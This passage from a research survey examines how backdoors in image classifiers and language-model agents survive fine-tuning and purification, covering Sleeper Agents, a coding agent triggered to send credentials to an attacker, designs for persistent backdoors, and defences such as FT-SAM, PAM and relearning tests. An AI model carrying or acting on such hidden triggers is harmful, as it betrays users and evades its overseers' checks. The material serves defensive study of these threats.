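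Chen and colleagues measured general abilities, not ASR, so their results don't show that larger models have wider backdoor basins. But a backdoor is also learned, and it may have its own basin inside the others. Clean fine-tuning could then move a model out of a narrow backdoor basin while keeping it well inside the basin for general language ability, which would fit what Zhao, Xie and colleagues observed.

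Chen and colleagues show theoretically that the size of a basin limits how much any fine-tuning, including adversarial fine-tuning, can degrade performance. They see this as a reason to enlarge basins. But if the enlarged basin in a backdoored model is the backdoor's, the same limit applies to how much a defender's fine-tuning can weaken the backdoor.

Measuring sharpness only at the trained weights can also mislead. In *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness*, Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2026) point out that a model may be in a small flat region next to sharp ones, or that its loss may be sharp on some of the data but look flat on average. Their method makes a short series of SAM-style changes to the weights, each computed on a small random batch, and measures sharpness after every step. The values stay steady if the flat region is wide and fluctuate if it is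 narrow. They report that this flags backdoored models that both test accuracy and ordinary sharpness miss.

The measure requires the training data, which someone who downloads a language model rarely has. Tan and colleagues address this with a cryptographic proof that lets the provider show the reported value is correct without revealing the data. They assume the provider can't choose or forge the dataset. That assumption would be false if an attacker both supplied the model and poisoned its training data.

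### Backdoors that last without a widened basin

Some backdoors in language models have survived further training even though nobody widened their basins. In the best-known early case, *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained models to write vulnerable code when a trigger was present. The backdoors could survive supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, and were most persistent in the largest models. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026), Huang, Puri and colleagues note that the adversarial training may have taught the models to recognize their triggers better instead of removing the behaviour.

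*BadAgent* (2024) reports similar persistence in agents, language models that act through tools such as a web browser or a command line. ASR was still above 90% after fine-tuning on clean data. The fine-tuning used QLoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones. This may have limited how far it could change the model's behaviour.

Later studies found that ordinary backdoors usually weaken, but by very different amounts. Cui, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, tested Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models. They assumed a cautious user who fine-tunes first on clean examples of the task the attacker targeted, then on unrelated tasks. In one test, fine-tuning on clean film reviews lowered the ASR of an ordinary trigger from 100% to 70%. Over several rounds of fine-tuning, standard backdoors lost 50% to 70% of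 their effectiveness, while one designed to persist kept more than 99%. Training methods that help a model retain old skills also helped it retain backdoors.

Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, tested whether backdoors in a coding agent survive the training that a developer might give it. When the code contained a trigger comment, the agent responded with a command that sent private credentials to the attacker. The developer's training consisted of 3,000 fine-tuning updates on clean records of solved programming tasks, followed by 150 steps of reinforcement learning (RL) that rewarded the agent for fixing bugs. The ordinary backdoors began with an ASR of 100%. The table shows the ASR that remained for these and for backdoors that the researchers designed to persist.

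| Model size | Ordinary, after fine-tuning | Ordinary, after RL | Designed to persist, after fine-tuning | Designed to persist, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 8% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
| 7 billion | 20% | 20% | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion | 7% | 8% | 37% | 36% |

Fine-tuning accounted for nearly all of the backdoor removal, but in the 7-billion-parameter model, further fine-tuning on the same data still didn't eliminate the backdoor. Reinforcement learning made almost no difference, but it ran for only 150 steps, so we can't tell from the table whether it is inherently worse than fine-tuning at removing backdoors.

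Each figure comes from 100 test cases, so a difference of one or two points means little. When the trigger appeared at the earliest possible point in the agent's work, the ASR of the 30-billion-parameter model rose from 6% to 12% after RL, which could also be chance. Zhan and colleagues note that one configuration in *Sleeper Agents* also showed a slight rise after RL. Hubinger and colleagues considered noise and improved ability as explanations for that rise.

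In *Sleeper Agents*, backdoors survived better in larger models, but the coding agents do not follow this pattern. The ordinary backdoor survived best in the 7-billion-parameter model, and the 30-billion model kept no more of it than the 3-billion one. This is a poor test of scale, though, because the largest model belongs to a newer family than the other two and uses only about 3 billion of its parameters at a time. Planting the backdoor had also damaged the largest model badly, cutting the share of software problems it solved on a standard benchmark from 33.7% to 6.7%, a drop that a developer who knew the original score would have noticed.

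### Width and direction together

Cui and colleagues and Zhan and colleagues explain persistence mainly by the direction in which clean training pushes the model. This is compatible with an explanation based on width. If fine-tuning changes the weights by d, then to second order

change in backdoor loss ≈ gᵀd + ½ dᵀHd

where g is the gradient of the backdoor loss at the starting weights and H is its Hessian. The second term is the one that matters in a sharp basin. The first can be positive or negative. If clean training happens to move the weights in a direction that also lowers the backdoor loss, it strengthens the backdoor.

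At an exact minimum of the backdoor loss, g is zero and only the curvature matters. A model trained on a mixture of clean and poisoned examples doesn't reach that minimum, because both kinds of example influence the same weights and the model never assigns a probability of exactly 1 to its output. The first term can then matter, particularly for small changes.

Cui and colleagues measured how closely the gradients of the clean and backdoor tasks aligned, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. The alignment was 0.20 for the ordinary backdoor that fell to 70% and 0.60 for the one that stayed at 100%. They took these gradients with respect to the model's internal representation of the text, not its weights, so the numbers are only indirect evidence about the formula. Two backdoors are also too few to establish a relationship.

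Zhan and colleagues compared more variants, first varying the backdoor's initial strength while holding its compatibility with clean training roughly constant, then doing the reverse. Stronger backdoors and more compatible ones both tended to have a higher ASR after fine-tuning. Strength here means a low initial backdoor loss, so a stronger backdoor's loss can rise further before the backdoor fails. A model can start deeper in a basin that is no flatter, so a backdoor could persist for this reason without the widening that Zhao, Xie and colleagues studied.

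Their first-order analysis leaves out curvature. Measuring the curvature of the backdoor loss along the fine-tuning path in the same coding agents would show how much it helps explain persistence beyond strength and direction. If agents with flatter basins kept a higher ASR than others with equally strong and equally compatible backdoors, that would be good evidence that basin width affects persistence.

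Such measurements would also make the persistence studies easier to compare. Fine-tuning on a clean film-review dataset involves a very different amount of training from 3,000 updates on long records of programming work, and a proverb in a user's prompt is a different kind of trigger from a comment that a coding agent comes across in a file. The number of updates is a poor measure of how far the weights moved, which also depends on the learning rate and on whether the training changes every weight. Reporting how far and in what direction the weights moved, along with ASR, would help distinguish a robust backdoor from one that survived because the fine-tuning was mild.

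### Flattening defences on language models

The closest earlier test of a flattening defence is a translation experiment by Karim and colleagues. They poisoned 10% of the data for a model that translates between English and German, so that certain trigger words produced a completely different output. They scored the model's output with BLEU, a 0-to-100 measure of how closely a text matches a reference. A high BLEU score on triggered sentences means that the backdoor works.

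Their method, FIP, lowered the score on triggered sentences from 99.2 to 3.0 and the score on clean sentences only from 27.0 to 26.6. FT-SAM lowered them to 6.1 and 26.2. Both defences evidently work on at least one model that generates text. But RNP, which combines unlearning with pruning, did slightly better than FT-SAM, at 5.2 and 26.4, so flattening wasn't necessary for a good result.

The experiment can't show how much the flattening contributed, because it doesn't compare the method with plain fine-tuning. The purification data may also have helped. Karim and colleagues randomly deleted words from the clean sentences and paraphrased them, which could have made the model less dependent on individual words and hence on the triggers. They fine-tuned for 10,000 steps and set aside 10% of the dataset as clean examples, which is a lot for a defender to have.

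It is unclear whether anyone has tested FT-SAM or FIP on a current large language model, though researchers in the field know of the idea. *Lethe* (2025), which purifies language models by what it calls knowledge dilution, cites FT-SAM, and Tan and colleagues mention work that uses SAM in unlearning, which aims to make a model forget particular data or knowledge.

Defenses that work on image classifiers or a translation model may not work on general-purpose language models. A few hundred pictures can represent all ten classes of CIFAR-10, but no small sample represents everything such a language model can do. Fine-tuning on a narrow sample could damage abilities that the sample leaves out. SAM has one advantage over random search in a language model's large parameter space, since its uphill step follows the gradient and can find steep directions that random changes miss. But it follows the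 gradient of the clean loss, so those directions may be unrelated to the backdoor.

The models that Zhao, Xie and colleagues built would be a good place to start. Researchers could fine-tune the versions with narrow and wide backdoor basins on the same clean data, with and without SAM, and compare their ASRs at equal distances from the starting weights. From a result only on the narrow basins, they could learn little about an attacker who had prepared for fine-tuning.

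Other kinds of defence already have results on large language models. *Backdoor Collapse* (Lin et al., 2026) describes a method that uses backdoors the defender knows about to eliminate unknown ones. The paper reports an average attack success rate of 4.41% across several benchmarks and model architectures, with clean accuracy within 0.5% of the original.

Huang and colleagues tested a related procedure on Qwen3-8B agents, with triggers such as a place name, a range of internet addresses or the language of a request. They planted a second backdoor in an already backdoored model, then trained the model to behave normally when the second trigger appeared. Planting the second backdoor alone erased about 56% of the original ones. After the further training, the original backdoor's attack success rate was below 5% in 35 of 40 runs, even though the training never used the original trigger.

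Models with several backdoors were more resistant. When Huang and colleagues planted two to four together, adding another erased only about 36% of them. In some of the other cases, the original trigger began to produce the new backdoor's response instead of its own. This suggests that the procedure works partly by overwriting the model's learned response to triggers. Clean text provides no direct signal for this overwriting, however flat the clean loss becomes.

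## Whether the backdoor returns after purification

The attack success rate (ASR) measures only whether the trigger still changes a network's output. After purification, a network may respond to the trigger too weakly to change its answer, yet need very little training to respond fully again. If someone later fine-tunes the purified model on data they haven't checked, a few poisoned examples could restore the backdoor.

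Suppose the backdoor in the two-weight example fires whenever b is above 0.5. Training on poisoned data put b at about 1, while a clean network has b at 0. A defence that lowers b to 0.4 cuts the ASR to zero, but the backdoor works again if b rises by just over 0.1, compared with just over 0.5 in the clean network.

A relearning test helps show whether purification fully removed a backdoor. Researchers briefly retrain the purified network on data that include a few triggered examples, give the same training to a network that never had the backdoor, and compare their attack success rates. They need the second network because any network will learn a backdoor from enough poisoned examples. If the purified network learns the backdoor faster, purification probably left part of it behind.

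### Retraining purified image classifiers

Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, tested whether backdoors return after several defences, including FT-SAM. On CIFAR-10, they retrained each purified network for five epochs on 1,000 images, at most ten of which had the trigger and the attacker's label. They kept the number low because even a clean network would have learned the backdoor from more triggered images.

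The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) before and after retraining for ResNet-18 networks whose original attack used a 5% poison rate. LC is a clean-label attack. FST is a fine-tuning defence that resets the network's final layer.

| Network | BadNets | Blended | SSBA | LC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never backdoored | 0.57% → 0.20% | 0.90% → 8.12% | 0.61% → 1.26% | 0.81% → 1.33% |
| Purified with the true trigger | 0.94% → 1.08% | 3.37% → 4.93% | 0.53% → 2.47% | 0.52% → 0.41% |
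| FT-SAM | 2.14% → 100% | 2.01% → 78.93% | 4.80% → 72.20% | 3.14% → 97.91% |
| ANP | 4.24% → 100% | 0.30% → 54.93% | 0.44% → 82.74% | 0.92% → 97.92% |
| FST | 0.78% → 100% | 0.81% → 99.87% | 0.63% → 85.53% | 0.41% → 90.36% |

Retraining raised the average attack success rate (ASR) of the FT-SAM networks from 3.0% to 87.3%, but the clean network's average ASR rose only to 2.7%. Min and colleagues report an average recovery of about 82% for ANP and 85% for FST.

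FT-SAM's results varied with the set-up. At a 10% poison rate, retraining raised the ASR of the Blended backdoor to only 32.16%, but that of BadNets still reached 100%. The average ASR after retraining was about 57% in two larger networks, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-161, and about 90% on CIFAR-100. FT-SAM evidently weakens some backdoors more than others. The radius was half of what Zhu and colleagues used for CIFAR-10, so a larger one might remove more of the backdoor.

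To purify a network with the true trigger, Min and colleagues fine-tuned it on real triggered images with their correct labels. A defender can't do this without knowing the trigger, but the low ASRs afterwards show that a once-backdoored network can resist relearning. This training also teaches the network to ignore the trigger, so it may do more than erase the backdoor. That could explain why the Blended ASR rose less in this network than in the one that had never been backdoored.

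FT-SAM could make any network quicker to learn a new trigger, so part of the rise may have nothing to do with the old backdoor. A control that applied FT-SAM to a clean network and then retrained it on the same triggered images would measure this effect, but the experiment didn't include one.

### The line back to the backdoored network

To find out why most purified networks relearned the backdoor so quickly, Min and colleagues measured the ASR along the straight line between the weights of the backdoored network (t = 0) and those of each purified one (t = 1). For the network purified with the true trigger, the ASR stayed at or near zero until t fell below about 0.2, where the backdoored weights made up more than 80% of the mixture. For the other defences, the ASR already exceeded 20% when t was just below 0.5.

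In the two-weight example, if a defence moves b from 1 to 0.4, the backdoor works at every point on the line where t is below 0.83. If the defence moves b to −1.5 instead, the backdoor works only where t is below 0.2, and retraining has to raise b by 2 to restore it.

Min and colleagues conclude that the usual defences leave the weights too close to those of the backdoored network. The ASR is already low there, so the defences don't move the weights any farther. The defender can't detect the problem from the clean error either, because it hardly changed along any of the lines. The backdoored and purified networks therefore seem to share a basin of the clean loss, even though the backdoor works only in the backdoored one.

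These lines, like those of Pham and colleagues, don't show how far the weights moved, so "too close" may not mean a shorter distance. The network purified with the true trigger may instead have moved in a direction that affects the backdoor more.

### Path-aware minimization

As a remedy, Min and colleagues propose path-aware minimization (PAM), which keeps pushing the network away from the backdoored weights after the ASR has fallen. Because the trigger is unknown, PAM first uses an existing method called BTI to search for changes to clean images that activate the backdoor. It then fine-tunes the network on clean images and these altered images, all with correct labels.

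Each update begins with a temporary step from the current weights w back towards the backdoored weights w₀:

w + ρ(w₀ − w)/‖w₀ − w‖

PAM temporarily steps from w back towards the backdoored weights w₀, computes the gradient there, and uses it to update w. Because the backdoor is stronger nearer to w₀, that gradient still works against it even when the backdoor no longer fires at w. SAM also takes a temporary step, but in a direction that increases the loss. D3 and TSC are also designed to move the model away from the backdoored weights, but neither uses a reconstructed trigger.

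After purification with PAM, the attack success rate averaged 2.2% across the four attacks in the table, and retraining raised it to only 4.6%. Clean accuracy fell from 94.6% to 92.7% during purification. On Tiny ImageNet, the attack success rate after retraining averaged 7.5%, and the highest was 14.26%, for SSBA.

A longer step back made the removal more durable. With the Blended attack, the ASR after retraining was 33.29% at ρ = 0.1, 10.06% at ρ = 0.3 and 0.30% at ρ = 0.9, while clean accuracy after purification fell from 94.03% to 91.99%. Min and colleagues used different values of ρ for different attacks on CIFAR-10, but a defender who doesn't know the attack can't choose ρ this way. They suggest choosing ρ so that clean accuracy stays above a set level, such as 92%.

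Min and colleagues also combined SAM with the altered images from BTI. This left an average ASR of 15.2%, which retraining raised to 96.5%. PAM and this combination use the same kind of data and differ mainly in the direction of the temporary step. The comparison is good evidence that flattening alone doesn't make removal durable and that moving away from the backdoored weights helps. However, they did not measure the curvature of either set of networks, and they report only one version of the combination.

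PAM did less well in a later test with ten attacks. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* reports that its average ASR rose from 12.86% before retraining to 45.18% after. Networks purified with the true trigger averaged 10.04% after retraining. Even the BadNets patch returned to an ASR of 58.10% against PAM. The paper attributes PAM's weakness to BTI's difficulty reconstructing triggers whose features overlap with those of ordinary images. The paper's own defence, which also searches for a substitute trigger, ended at an ASR of 12.48%, but it cut average clean accuracy from 90.32% to 84.18%.

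One of the ten attacks, Refool, uses a trigger that looks like a reflection. After retraining, its ASR was 82.50% with PAM, but also 70.80% in the network purified with the true trigger. The retraining data may have been enough to teach this backdoor almost from scratch. Results for a clean network on each attack would show whether this happened, but the table doesn't include them.

Work on unlearning in language models also suggests that distance isn't a sufficient explanation. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) argues that an update should focus on weights that matter to the unwanted knowledge and avoid those that matter to everything else. Even a small update of this kind can last, but a large change to the wrong weights can make a model look robust when it isn't. PAM's success may similarly depend on which direction the reconstructed triggers push the weights.

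### Comparing activations inside the networks

Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, looked for remaining backdoors without retraining the networks. Their backdoor existence coefficient compares how a purified network, its backdoored original and a clean network process the same triggered images. The calculation has three steps:

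1. In each layer of the backdoored network, find the neurons whose activations change most when the trigger is present.
2. Measure how similar the activations of these neurons are in the purified and backdoored networks, and do the same for the clean and backdoored networks.
3. Rescale the similarity in each layer so that the clean network scores 0 and the backdoored one scores 1, then average over the layers.

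For one layer, the score is

(S_purified − S_clean)/(1 − S_clean)

where each S is a network's similarity to the backdoored network. If the clean network has a similarity of 0.2 and the purified one 0.6, the layer scores 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. The calculation requires the trigger, the backdoored original and a clean network, so it is a laboratory measure that a defender can't use.

Many purified networks had high scores despite an ASR close to zero. Zhu, Liang and Wu plot the scores without tabulating them, but they describe FT-SAM's as relatively low and FST's as notably high. They suggest that FST disrupts the backdoor mainly by resetting the last layer, which leaves the earlier layers' response to the trigger in place. They also reactivated dormant backdoors, but on CIFAR-10 the same procedure succeeded 85% of the time on clean networks, compared with 94% on purified ones.

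A low score doesn't mean a network will resist relearning. FT-SAM scored relatively low here, but its backdoors returned quickly in the tests by Min and colleagues. A similar mismatch appears in *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*, which uses a transformed version of the coefficient. Against BadNets, the adversarial-training defence SAU scored 0.17, but its ASR after retraining was 96.90%. ANP scored 0.62, but its ASR after retraining was 3.60%.

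The coefficient measures how the network responds to the trigger now, while the relearning test measures how easily a few gradient steps can change that response. A network could therefore process triggered images much as a clean network does and still have weights close to ones that make the backdoor work.

The original coefficient is negative when a purified network resembles the backdoored one less than a clean network does, so the paper passes it through a sigmoid, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A clean network should then score 0.5 and a backdoored one 0.73, yet some of the published scores are as high as 0.85. The transformed scores may be useful for ranking defences, but they can't be read on the original scale.

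### Relearning in language models

The result of a relearning test can depend on how long the retraining lasts. In *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, Fu and Gao (2026) studied backdoors in adapters, which are small sets of trained weights added to a fixed language model. Their basic defence finds the direction in which the trigger most changes each adapter module's output and removes that direction. In a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion weights, this lowered the ASR to zero.

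After one epoch of training on five poisoned examples, the purified model's ASR was 100%, while the same model without the backdoored adapter was still at 0%. After two epochs, both were at 100%. Checking only after the second epoch would have shown no difference, and testing only the purified model would not have shown how much of the relearning was due to the old backdoor.

Fu and Gao next removed more directions over six rounds. The part of the adapter's response that depended on the trigger fell from 58% of its original size after the first round to 12% after the last, and the ASR after one epoch of retraining fell from 100% to 0%. By this measure, the purified model was as slow to relearn the backdoor as a model that never had it. Each ASR comes from only 12 test prompts, so the steady decline over the rounds is more convincing than any single figure.

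The size of the weight change didn't explain the result. When random noise more than doubled the backdoored adapter's overall size, the attack success rate was still 100% after one epoch. Randomly rotating the adapter's weights, which kept their size the same but destroyed their alignment with the trigger, gave a rate of 0%.

Training can also make a model more resistant to a backdoor than the clean model it started from. After two epochs on poisoned examples, an adapter first trained on 1,000 harmless examples had an attack success rate of 42%, while the model without an adapter had reached 100%. The adapter also reached 100% by the third epoch. Slow relearning can result from other training that opposes the attacker's examples, so it doesn't by itself prove that a backdoor is gone.

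*Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* includes a similar test on a model with 7 billion weights. After two pruning defences, the backdoor regained a high ASR with as few as 50 poisoned examples, but it returned substantially more slowly after the paper's own projection method. The test had no baseline model that was never backdoored, so it shows which defence lasts longer but not whether any of them removed the backdoor completely.

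### Flattening the loss of the behaviour to be removed

In language-model unlearning, SAM has made removal harder to reverse. Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, started from an objective with two parts. The forget loss is low when the model no longer produces the unwanted material, and the retain loss is low when it still performs well on other material. They applied SAM only to the forget loss:

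minimize over w: [max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of forget loss(w + ε)] + λ × retain loss(w)

The inner maximization searches for the small weight change that best restores the unwanted knowledge, which is roughly what someone retraining the model would try to do. The outer minimization then trains the model to keep that knowledge suppressed even after that change.

In one experiment, Fan and colleagues made a language model with 7 billion weights forget hazardous biological knowledge, then retrained it on some of the forgotten examples. The table gives the model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about this knowledge, so lower scores are better. All versions of the model in the table use the same basic unlearning method. One adds random noise to the weights during unlearning instead of SAM's worst-case change, and another penalizes the curvature of the forget loss directly.

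| Retraining | No smoothing | SAM | Curvature penalty | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 26% | 25% | 26% |
| 20 examples, one epoch | 43% | 30% | 38% | 35% |
| 60 examples, one epoch | 63% | 55% | 57% | 59% |
| 20 examples, three epochs | 63% | 41% | 48% | 58% |

SAM gave the most durable forgetting in every case, but it only slowed relearning. It also lowered accuracy on a general knowledge test from 44% to 42%. The other kinds of smoothing helped too, which is some evidence that the shape of the forget loss matters. But the direct curvature penalty worked less well than SAM, so low curvature may not be the whole explanation.

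Later results are mixed. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) found that SAM slightly reduced relearning in some settings, but not consistently. *Beyond Superficial Unlearning* (2026) extends the approach to models that process both images and text, using SAM to keep removed hallucinations from returning after retraining.

SAM's success in unlearning doesn't carry over to FT-SAM, because the two methods flatten different losses. Fan and colleagues have examples of what the model should forget, so they can compute a loss that rises when the unwanted behaviour returns. The equivalent for a backdoor would be the loss on triggered images with their correct labels, which a defender can't compute without the trigger. FT-SAM instead flattens the loss on clean images. Weight changes that raise this loss may not strengthen the backdoor, in which case FT-SAM doesn't train the network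 to resist the backdoor's return.

Flattening the forget loss makes the removal hard to undo, whereas Pham and colleagues used flatness to make the backdoor hard to remove.

Min and colleagues came closest to flattening the loss on triggered images when they combined SAM with reconstructed triggers, but the backdoors still returned. Flattening that loss may not help, or the reconstructed triggers may have been too inaccurate, since models resisted relearning the backdoor even after ordinary fine-tuning with the real triggers. Researchers who planted the backdoor themselves could test these explanations by fine-tuning on real triggered images with and without SAM, then increasing the retraining until the backdoor begins to return. If it took more retraining to return with SAM, flattening the loss on triggered images would help, and the remaining obstacle for defenders would be finding the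 trigger.
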